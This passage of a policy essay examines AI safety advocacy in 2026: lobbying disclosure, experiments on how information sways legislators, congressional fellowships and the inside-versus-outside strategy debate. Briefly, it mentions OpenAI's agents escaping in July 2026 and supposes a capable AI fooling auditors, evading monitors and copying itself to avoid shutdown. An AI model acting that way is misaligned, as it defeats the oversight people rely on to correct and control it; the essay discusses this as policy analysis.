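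That may have been changing by November. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado with Public First's help, had made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and Rutinel might have won on another platform.

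Public First's funding also makes it harder to describe the safety movement as opposed to the industry. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from using its gifts on elections. The condition is weaker than it appears, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on its other work and save other donors' money for elections. Opponents can easily attack a legislator for accepting this help, as Leading the Future did with Bores.

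### What funders can't check

An advocate who lets officials take the credit has trouble proving her own contribution. Jason Green-Lowe, for example, felt unable to name the three congressional offices that he said had accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits. His funders could have asked him for the names in confidence and called the staffers. Most donors can't do that, and a staffer may exaggerate an advocate's contribution to be polite.

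A public exchange about Segerie's work in France shows how hard it is to attribute results. In his account of private advocacy, he credited major developments in AI governance to people working out of sight, and said CeSIA had taken part in some of them. A commenter who works closely with the same French circles doubted that CeSIA's actions had produced the results Segerie partly credited to it, and said attribution in this field was very hard to measure.

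Segerie replied that he had credited CeSIA only with results that outsiders could check or would soon be able to. These included amendments to an international reporting scheme's questions for AI companies, and part of a UNESCO draft on "red lines", or things AI should never do. He conceded that opening with the long list made CeSIA's share look larger than it was, and edited the post to say that CeSIA had been absent from "the vast majority of those rooms". The commenter said this settled most of his worry about attribution.

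A reader can confirm that a sentence is in the UNESCO draft, but not that it would be missing without CeSIA. Segerie measures his success largely by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that officials have influenced the advocate. He has a point, and the count would be better evidence of CeSIA's influence if Segerie included only proposals that officials had first resisted.

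An advocate could also give a funder dated copies of her drafts to compare with the text the legislator later introduced. A match wouldn't prove that the legislator would have written something else without her, but it would rule out the possibility that she invented her claim afterwards.

### Flattery and uncorrected mistakes

The commenter's other, more serious objection was that critics can see and challenge a bad public argument but not a private memo, so nothing improves the next memo. When only three or four officials matter, one organisation's poor advice can also make them unwilling to listen to any other group, and the other groups may never learn why. He added that a trusted advisor has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, and may end up slowing change.

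Segerie, who warns advisors against becoming sycophants, offers a partial answer when he says that reputation is everything in such small circles. An official can stop calling someone whose advice turns out badly. But he can only punish mistakes he notices, and he is unlikely to complain about an advisor who keeps telling him that his preferred measure is safe.

The commenter wanted insiders to explain openly what they believe and why, so that officials trust their reasoning and don't just value the political cover. A group could do this and still hold private meetings. It could ask a sceptical outsider to read its memos before sending them, and publish them a year or two later with the official's name removed. ControlAI's British work has had more outside scrutiny than CeSIA's mainly because García Martínez published the method and the numbers.

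### Who wrote the law?

Voters have their own interest in knowing who drafted a bill, but they can learn little about this from lobbying registers. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to paid lobbyists who make more than one contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Its quarterly reports list the amount spent, the lobbyists' names, the bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted.

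Lobbying reports don't have to say which members or staffers the lobbyists met, which side they took or what text they supplied. A group that wrote a clause of the FRONTIER Act and a company that tried to delete that clause could file nearly identical entries. Unpaid volunteers don't have to register.

Britain's statutory register is narrower still. Under the Transparency of Lobbying Act of 2014, it covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It leaves out organisations' own staff and any contact with backbenchers, so ControlAI's briefings fall outside it on both counts. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside bodies, usually with a few words on the subject. Parliament's papers list the MPs who back an amendment but not the people who drafted it. The public knows that ControlAI helped write NC12 because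 ControlAI chose to announce it.

Anyone can look up how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent to help Bores, although some of the network's money comes from donors it doesn't have to name. No comparable record shows who proposed each clause of the RAISE Act.

One defence of giving officials credit for bills that others drafted is that the text is public and the legislator who introduces it answers for it. This defence works when opponents have the time and skill to find flaws. On a technical subject, knowing who drafted the bill helps them decide where to look. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government halt a model only through a judge, and a reader who knows that an AI company wrote that clause will examine it more carefully. Safety groups that want companies to disclose their drafts would be inconsistent if they kept their own secret.

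Disclosure needn't take much credit away from the politician. California's official analyses named SB 53's outside sponsors, yet NDTV Profit still called Wiener one of the "architects" of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. Opponents and reporters read committee analyses, but few voters do. Congress could get a similar result by requiring a bill's sponsor to list the organisations that supplied text, much as the European Parliament makes its lead members list outside bodies that gave them input. The legislator's office would then be responsible for disclosure, and an advocate wouldn't have to break a confidence for people to learn what she had written.

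## Does expert information change what legislators do?

Much of what AI safety advocates tell legislators is about the technology, such as what frontier models can do and what an audit would check. Political scientists have run experiments on whether this kind of information changes what officials do. One experiment was about AI, but it measured only whether legislators paid attention.

### Emails about AI

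*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering every state legislator in the country, to invite legislators to a webinar on AI that December. They worked with a group that *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls a leading non-partisan AI think tank.

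Each office was randomly assigned one of six versions. Two told a story, two gave neutral facts with a fact sheet attached, and two controls only described the think tank and linked to its website. In each pair, one version was about technological competition and the other was about ethics. The competition story covered the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story covered Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

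The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, 128 of every 1,000 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with stories. Although the figure for stories is higher, Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones with legislators of both parties.

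The result is harder to interpret because the control emails linked to a think tank's home page, which is less inviting than a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest. Part of the increase may only show that people click on more interesting links. A click also doesn't show how the legislator later voted, or even whether the legislator was the one who clicked.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than others. The main state laws on frontier AI so far also come from three well-staffed legislatures. This pattern is a problem for advocates who hope to help the legislatures that most lack expertise. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. With AI bills now before nearly every state legislature, an introductory email about AI probably gets less attention than it did in 2021.

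Stories seem to help on other technical subjects too. Penn State researchers tested emails to policymakers about substance use research. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports that policymakers engaged more when the sender shared a personal experience.

An Idaho case suggests that a story can sometimes help change legislators' positions as well as attract their attention. In 2019, Idaho's legislature debated a bill to let the public inspect the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. According to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a lawsuit over the state's own use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill,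 and an amended version passed unanimously. The amendment also removed a requirement that the tools be free of bias, so the vote can't be attributed to the story alone.

Advocates worried about catastrophic risk had no such story for years, because the events they feared hadn't happened. They have had a real one since OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and it may be more useful in a meeting than another forecast.

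### Briefings and cosponsors

Adam Zelizer tested whether information leads legislators to support bills publicly. He spent a couple of years working for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explains that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each one on four of the bills, chosen at random, so he could compare the bills he had explained with those he hadn't.

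*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) summarizes the results of Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, and reports that a briefing raised the share of legislators who cosponsored a bill by about 5 percentage points, an increase of roughly 60%. If every member of a 99-member chamber received the briefing, a bill would have about 13 cosponsors instead of eight. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other bills, since a legislator with limited time might have cosponsored a bill Zelizer explained instead of one he didn't.

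The dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) helps to explain the effect. Information increased support mostly by making legislators less uncertain, and it had the most influence on bills they were already ideologically inclined to favour. Briefings and cues from close colleagues also had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. García Martínez asks each parliamentarian she briefs which colleague to see next, so these introductions may do more than get her extra meetings.

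In 2016, Camp and colleagues returned to the same legislature to test whether it matters who gives the briefing. They assigned 24 legislators to an outside advocate and 29 to a veterans' caucus staffer, and left 28 without a briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and hosted a public-access television show where he interviewed its members. He and the staffer presented the same research and covered four of 16 bills with each legislator they briefed.

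The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators in person. His legislators were no more likely than the control group to cosponsor the bills he explained, and if anything slightly less likely. Legislators assigned to the staffer were over 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to cosponsor. But two popular bills, by chance, came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, and after adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at 4 points.

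They suggest that non-partisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only two people. Camp and colleagues say the same staffer had taken part in the previous year's experiment, and Zelizer says he gave those briefings, so the staffer was probably Zelizer. A political scientist who had already spent a year explaining veterans' bills to these legislators may have been better at briefing them than the advocate was.

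Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a northeastern state with a well-paid, full-time legislature. In 2016 a lobbyist for a private college emailed 210 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two state budget items, one for student aid and one for college buildings. Each legislator also received a one-page research sheet on one of the two items, chosen at random. The lobbyist repeated this in 2017 with 206 legislators and also sent paper copies. The sheets had no measurable effect in either year.

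Every legislator received the request to tweet, so these two experiments tested only what the research sheet added to it. Hardly anyone tweeted, which makes a small effect hard to detect. In 2017, legislators who received no sheet on an item in either year supported it 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those who received a sheet in one year and 1.2% for those who received one in both. With roughly 200 observations on each side, chance could produce a gap of about three points in a single year, so even a doubling of the rate might have gone undetected.

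In the last experiment, the president of a college association emailed randomly chosen legislators from a group of 196 and did not contact the rest. The email gave his forecasts of the economic benefits of private campuses and asked for a tweet supporting student aid. None of the 196 posted one. Dozens of colleges were lobbying on the same subject at the time, so one more email may have made little difference.

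### Dinners, researchers and mayors

Not all lobbying experiments have failed. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and three colleagues studied lobbyists who approached legislators' staffers about an education item in a state budget. Camp and colleagues report that legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but did not change when the lobbying took place in the capitol building.

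A dinner gives the lobbyist more time and a more relaxed listener, and it may also make the staffer feel she owes him something. AI safety advocates would have trouble doing the same in Washington, because congressional ethics rules generally stop registered lobbyists from buying staffers meals.

Max Crowley and colleagues tested a method closer to Segerie's useful assistant. Their experiment, described in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), connected congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. Staff first asked offices what they were working on, then found researchers who could help. Offices assigned to the programme later reported that they valued research more for understanding issues, and their bills used research more than those of the control offices. However, a bill can cite more research without proposing a different policy.

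The largest effect on policy was in Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one experiment, they told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. In another, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them.

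| Study | What officials received | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails with stories or facts about AI | Over 7,300 state legislative offices | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | Up 34% for stories and 28% for facts, relative to control |
| Zelizer | Briefings in person from a caucus staffer | About 75 state legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | Up about 5 points |
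| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | The same briefings from an advocate or a staffer | 81 state legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | None for the advocate, up 4 points for the staffer |
| Camp and colleagues, other three | Emailed research from two lobbyists | 196 to 210 state legislators each time | Supportive tweets | None detected |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbying of staffers at dinner or in the capitol | Offices in a state legislature | Legislators' public support | Up 12 points, only after dinner |
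| Crowley and colleagues | Contact with researchers on current work | Congressional offices | Use of research in bills | Increased |
| Hjort and colleagues | Evidence on tax reminder letters | Brazilian municipalities | Adoption of the letters | Up 10 points |

### Why the results differ

How easy it was to act on the information doesn't explain where it had the most effect. A good many mayors changed how their towns collect taxes, which takes much more work than writing a tweet, something almost no legislators did.

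But the mayors had more to gain. Nearly every mayor wants more revenue, and they learned from the research about a cheap way to raise it that didn't require winning a vote. A legislator who already favoured the grants for college buildings learned from the lobbyist's sheet that the programme was short of money, but the sheet gave him no new reason to say so publicly. Information seems to help officials act on their existing goals more than it changes those goals. Zelizer's result on prior agreement and the theory of lobbying as a subsidy also fit this pattern.

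By that reasoning, advocates should expect little from explaining AI risk to a legislator who thinks new rules would do more harm than good. They could get more from explaining an audit clause to a legislator who already wants rules but is afraid of supporting a badly written one.

Trust in the source probably matters too. The study of veterans' bills changed only the messenger, so the staffer's advantage can't have come from better facts. Like the advocate in that study, AI safety groups want something from the legislator, and she knows it. Their information is also harder to check. A legislator can look up how many colleges applied for a grant, but not whether a future model will escape its developer's control.

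Academics may be more persuasive. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 about whom to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did, and were somewhat less inclined to listen to academics in general. But both parties, on average, ranked academics and think tanks second of seven groups on social and ethical questions, and third on security and competitiveness. Fewer than 2% of the legislators emailed responded, and none of the respondents were from California or Texas, so the results are a rough guide at best.

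Two Colorado bills are consistent with the survey. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, insurers testified against it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and law enforcement, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had.

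The academics may have helped, but the bills differed in other ways. The insurance industry has lobbied legislatures for decades, while the facial recognition company that opposed the second bill was five years old. Police representatives were also divided. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the second bill escaped a partisan fight partly because it dealt with schools as well as police.

Timing may account for some of the null results. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists approached legislators when the content of the bills was largely settled. Experts might have more influence earlier, when a few people are still deciding what a bill will say. In Idaho, the head of a trade group for bail insurers was central to drafting and amending the bill on pretrial algorithms. His members stood to lose business if algorithms led judges to release more people without bail.

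None of these experiments has tested whether early technical advice changes the contents of a bill, which is what AI safety advocates most want to know. This effect would be difficult to measure because each bill is different and only a few offices are drafting one on AI safety at any time.

Judging by the experiments so far, advocates should probably spend more time on the people legislators already trust. A committee's lawyer or a legislature's research office can pass on a good explanation more credibly than the group that wrote it. But the advocate then has less control over the message, and staff who take their neutrality seriously will also ask the other side.

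### Experts on the staff

If legislators trust people who work for them more than outsiders, a legislature could employ its own experts. A research project at Rutgers (2024) starts from a similar premise, that the most influential go-betweens for research may already be inside government. Earlier work found that state legislators with a scientific education were often trusted sources for their colleagues.

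Congress tried providing legislators with expert information on a large scale through the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Committee heads requested its studies, and a board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some studies were quick responses and others cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer. The committee that requested a report received it in full, and every member could read a summary.

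This arrangement dealt with several problems that weaken outside advocates. The experts worked for Congress, and neither party controlled them. They could start work when a committee first took an interest in a subject, before its members had to take sides on a bill. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute describes the role as a broker who helps legislators "understand what they're not being told".

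The OTA's long list of reports shows that committees kept asking for its work, but it doesn't show whether that work changed their bills. The office had too few defenders to survive the drive for smaller government that Republican Newt Gingrich led in the 1990s. When both parties find an office's reports useful, neither may have a strong reason to fight for the office.

The Office of Technology Assessment's final annual budget would be about $45 million in today's money. Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though only some of that concerned AI. Kosar thinks the office's partial successor at the Government Accountability Office is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. He also says voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for hiring more.

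Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published one of the world's first parliamentary studies of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release. That is fast for a parliament, but a company can send someone to brief a committee the following week.

### Fellows and the people who pay them

Fellowships are a cheaper way to bring in experts. An outside organisation pays a scientist or engineer to work in a legislator's office, typically for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the best-known programme. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies.

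Fellows do ordinary staff work. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes how Wagstaff joined Senator Mark Kelly's office in 2023 after many years as a machine-learning researcher at NASA. She analysed AI bills, developed ideas for new ones, met companies and constituents, and trained the staff to use AI. She also worked on space and aviation legislation. An organisation that funds a fellow because it cares about AI therefore also funds whatever other work the senator needs.

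In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* questioned the funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship. The institute received its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported that this money supported more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was also one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI.

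Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network that would steer Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from present harms such as bias. They also worried that the rules the network favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected this account and described the fellowship as a way to bring expertise into government, not to promote a particular policy.

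In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also paying for fellows, by supporting a special AAAS group of AI fellows in the Senate. This was Wagstaff's group, and its six members included former employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta. The same objection therefore applied to AAAS, a much older and more established scientific body, and to funders with more directly commercial interests.

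The experiments make these complaints more serious. If a legislator believes facts from a staffer that she would discount from a lobbyist, paying for a staffer could influence her more effectively than paying for a lobbyist. This influence is also harder for the public to see, because a fellow who advises the senator she works for isn't lobbying and won't appear in a lobbying report.

The case for fellowships is that the funder gives up control once the fellow starts work. She reports to the member, who can ignore her advice and has many other people to consult. The funder can't attend her meetings or direct her drafting. But a programme can influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing people who already share its concerns. Fellows may also hope to work later for organisations with the same funder. To judge Horizon's defence, an outsider would need to know how it selects fellows,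 which offices they go to, and whether anyone tells them what to say.

The programmes and the dispute over them have continued. In 2026 Transformer still listed Horizon among the main routes for technical experts into Congress and federal agencies, and reported complaints that fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. The Foundation for American Innovation now runs its own fellowship to train conservative staff in AI policy, and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A wider range of programmes makes one funder less likely to supply most of the AI expertise in Congress, though all still depend on private money.

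Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He still asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". If Congress hired its own experts, that would settle the dispute over who pays them, but it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

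### Do fellows change bills?

Wagstaff traces one bill, the Consumers LEARN AI Act, back to a list of possible AI bills that she drew up. Kelly gave feedback on the list and set priorities, and a team developed the ideas. The act would have the secretary of commerce create a national strategy and a public campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2024 with Mike Rounds, a Republican. A companion bill followed in the House that September, and members reintroduced the proposal in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education.

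This is reasonable evidence that a fellow helped to write a bill, although it comes from the fellow herself. It is much weaker evidence that she changed what Congress did. Kelly might have introduced a different AI bill without her, and this one doesn't appear on her February 2026 list of AI measures that had become law. A public education campaign is also easy for both parties to support, so this case is weak evidence about whether fellows can strengthen rules that companies oppose.

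There is better evidence that offices want fellows. Wagstaff says that 36 AAAS congressional fellows had about 90 openings, so more than half of the openings went unfilled. But a fellow costs an office little or nothing, so an office short of staff would probably welcome any capable person. Even an office that values a fellow highly might give her no influence over its AI bills.

The shortage of fellows would make a fair experiment possible. When several offices want the same fellow and she would be equally happy in any of them, the programme could assign her by lottery. Researchers could then compare the bills and amendments that the winning and losing offices produced over the next few years. They would need several years of lotteries to collect a useful sample, and they would have to read the bills as well as count them.

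Even then, they would miss some of a fellow's work. Wagstaff lists technical analysis of proposed AI bills first among her duties, and a fellow who persuades a senator not to support an unworkable bill leaves nothing in the public record to count.

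## Would public pressure work better?

An expert on a senator's staff can improve a bill only if the senator wants to pass one. Some advocates therefore think they would do more good by campaigning in public until politicians want to act. The two sides disagree about which approach should get additional advocates and donations, but hardly anyone wants to abolish the other approach. Segerie, whose organisation works mostly through private memos, thinks both should exist.

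### The argument for working quietly

The case for the insider approach has four premises.

1. Officials will accept small safety measures, such as incident reporting, when they would refuse a moratorium.
2. A small measure is better than none, and later laws can build on it.
3. Officials rely on people they have learned to trust, and public attacks destroy that trust.
4. Public campaigns turn an issue into a contest between parties, while quiet work lets both parties support the same bill.

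If all four hold, an extra advocate reduces more risk by helping officials in private than by campaigning.

Segerie relies most on the first two. He thinks outsiders who aim for a moratorium sometimes neglect more modest requests that have a serious chance of passing. He also doubts that officials need many more warnings, because events such as the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model have alarmed them more than any open letter did. But he concedes that Mythos mostly changed their minds about cyberattacks, not yet about biological weapons or loss of control.

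California's experience partly supports the first premise. Newsom vetoed the stronger SB 1047, then signed SB 53 a year later. But the veto also led him to set up the working group whose report SB 53's supporters relied on, so the stronger bill may have helped the weaker one pass. Congress provides weaker evidence for the premise, since it has passed neither the Center for AI Policy's full licensing draft nor its narrower ones.

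Trust accumulates, but it can vanish quickly. Segerie acknowledges that access to a minister's office depends on who holds the post and probably ends on election day. Legislators and public opinion change more slowly, and one hostile government can't undo work on them as easily.

The premise about partisanship is the weakest, since a policy can become partisan simply because one party's president adopted it. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. AI safety advocates had promoted such measures to officials without a mass campaign, but President Trump still revoked the order on his first day back in office. The 2026 bills have Republican sponsors, though, which suggests that the party's hostility was never very deep.

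### The argument for pressure

The opposing case also has four premises. It uses the idea of the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support without seeming extreme.

1. Officials rarely act outside the Overton window.
2. Advocates who help officials have to stay inside the window, while public campaigns can widen it.
3. Companies have far more private access than safety groups, which therefore can't win a contest of access.
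4. The measures now inside the window wouldn't prevent the worst outcome, the loss of control over AI more capable than people.

On this view, an extra advocate does more by changing what officials can support than by helping them with what they already support.

Gabriel Alfour objects to measuring insiders' success by citations in official documents. If officials cite only language they already find acceptable, the insiders they cite may have stopped asking for anything difficult. Supporters of an "outside game" add that politicians need visible public support before they can defy a rich industry. They also think a simple demand, such as a pause, puts the burden on companies to prove that their systems are safe.

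Segerie partly agrees. An early draft of his essay said the general public has no power, but he dropped the claim. He now points out that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it, not because experts ranked it first. His group commissioned a French poll that found nine-to-one support for "red lines" on AI, and it uses the result to reassure political advisers.

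That example also shows a gap in the second premise. The poll measured opinions that French voters already held, and CeSIA could use them without demonstrations. To show that campaigns widen the window, their supporters would need evidence that a campaign changed opinion or political behaviour more than accidents and new models would have anyway.

### Do small measures add up?

The two sides' disagreement is partly about engineering. Segerie describes most current AI governance as defence in depth, which safety engineers often picture as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

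Suppose an audit, a monitoring system and an emergency shutdown each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand, so each new layer is very valuable. But a capable AI that wanted to escape might use the same ability to plan ahead to fool the auditors, hide from the monitors and copy itself before anyone shut it down. In that case, three layers could fail almost as often as one.

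Segerie thinks this is a serious problem for technical safeguards. He is more hopeful about laws, because an audit rule, a limit on releases and a liability rule tend to fail for different reasons. He also argues that a layer can be worth having for the evidence it produces. If monitoring catches an AI deceiving its developer, politicians may accept measures they would have refused before.

This reply works only if someone outside the company learns what happened. SB 53's duty to report deceptive models is a small measure that helps with this, but the law's lack of audits weakens it because the state depends on the company to notice the deception and report it. An insider who accepts a small measure therefore has good reason to prefer one that informs outsiders over one that only asks companies to be careful.

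### How large is industry's advantage?

Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, counts 307 at six companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The two totals don't show how fast lobbying has grown, because the second leaves out Amazon, which had 126 of the 299, and adds Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Meta's number rose from 65 to 86, while Alphabet's fell from 90 to 88.

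Lobbying spending has risen at the companies most concerned with frontier AI. The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier. The exact total is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

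Companies also use the insider approach, and they can afford much more of it. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. It also cites academics who warn that these lobbyists gain an edge over impartial groups by presenting their visits as education.

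But these totals don't measure opposition to safety laws. Large technology companies would employ most of these lobbyists anyway, to work on copyright, privacy and electricity. The companies also disagree with each other. In Illinois, Munis reports, OpenAI backed a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some disasters, while Anthropic backed a rival bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic's federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

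The difference in access to ministers is starker in Britain. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and 314 of these took place at the technology department, about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered others there by almost nine to one, by lgonza's count. ControlAI is nearly absent from the record of ministers' meetings, partly because it chose to brief backbenchers instead. Those briefings would appear in a list of MPs' meetings, but nobody publishes one.

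Safety groups can't match industry's access, but they wouldn't necessarily do better in public, because companies can also buy advertisements and fund candidates. The argument for public pressure also depends on money buying less when voters care about a subject. Segerie gives an example from the American midterms, where he thinks local anger at data centres could undo the work of a $200 million super PAC. Voters can't see a missing audit the way they can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bills.

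### The defeat of the state-law moratorium

Public opposition won its largest victory so far in the summer of 2025, against the ten-year ban on state AI laws in the House's budget bill. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation, saying a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult.

Groups that agreed on little else opposed the ban: child safety groups, labour unions, right-wing populists and AI safety groups. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, at first agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. Critics said the exceptions were too weak, and she withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove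 the ban.

The margin makes opposition to the ban look larger than it was. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban. Even Cruz, who had spent weeks fighting for it, voted to remove it. He and others presumably saw that they would lose and didn't want to be on record defending it. The contest was probably close until Blackburn changed sides.

It is also hard to say how much AI safety groups contributed, because nobody has measured it, and governors and attorneys general defend their own powers whether or not an advocacy group asks them to. The groups' main contribution may have been organising, or they may not have mattered much.

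Efforts to override state AI laws continued after the vote. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but gave up. In December 2025 Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws. Four of the five main proposals offered to Congress in 2026 would also have overridden some state rules.

However, the terms of preemption changed. The 2025 ban would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. All four 2026 proposals that included preemption also imposed duties on AI companies, such as audits, incident reports or precautions against catastrophe. Opponents of the ban can fairly claim credit for this change, although the accidents of 2026 also made it harder to offer states nothing in return for preemption.

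### Why blocking is easier than passing

Opponents of a measure need to stop it at only one of the many points where a bill can fail, and they don't have to agree on what should replace it. A governor who wanted to protect her state's powers and a parent worried about chatbots could both oppose the moratorium without agreeing on why.

Passing an AI safety bill would be much harder than removing the moratorium. In July 2025 the Senate had 53 Republicans, and an amendment to a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat and independent opposed it. An AI safety bill in the new Senate would also need four Republicans, but every Democrat would have to accept the same text, and the bill would still have to get past the House and the president.

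To block a bill, advocates need speed, many different messengers, and a reason for a few legislators to fear voting yes. To pass one, they need people who can draft legislation, a legislator willing to spend months on it, and a coalition that will accept concessions. Adding members helps a coalition block a bill but can make concessions harder, because each new member has something it won't trade away.

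Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes this criticism of the American safety movement in *The Flood*. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered strong federal safety rules in exchange for preempting many state laws, which he considers a real bargain. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan that, by his account, ignored the draft's safety merits and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

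Leicht thinks the groups had chosen to wait, believing they would get a better bargain later, and had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium. Most of that alliance would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier AI, since those rules do little for their own causes. He worries less about this draft, which he thinks would have failed anyway, than about what other politicians learn from it. Members willing to try an unusual compromise on AI safety may come to expect a reprimand and an attack ad.

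Leicht admits he liked the draft, and he doesn't call the groups' choices unreasonable. Events since he wrote partly support their decision to wait. July's FRONTIER Act had a narrower override than the June draft, and by the end of November Trahan had proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Either the advertisements or her party's gains in the midterms may have influenced her. But the July bill no longer seems to limit its override to three years, and Congress has still passed nothing. Waiting would do far more harm if dangerous systems are two years away than if they are ten years away.

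### A public list of minimum terms

In September 2026 the same groups tried to say what they would accept. While John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. It set three conditions for any federal law on AI:

- The government, not the companies, must have the power to set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
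- Audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent.
- Federal rules must be a floor, leaving states free to add their own.

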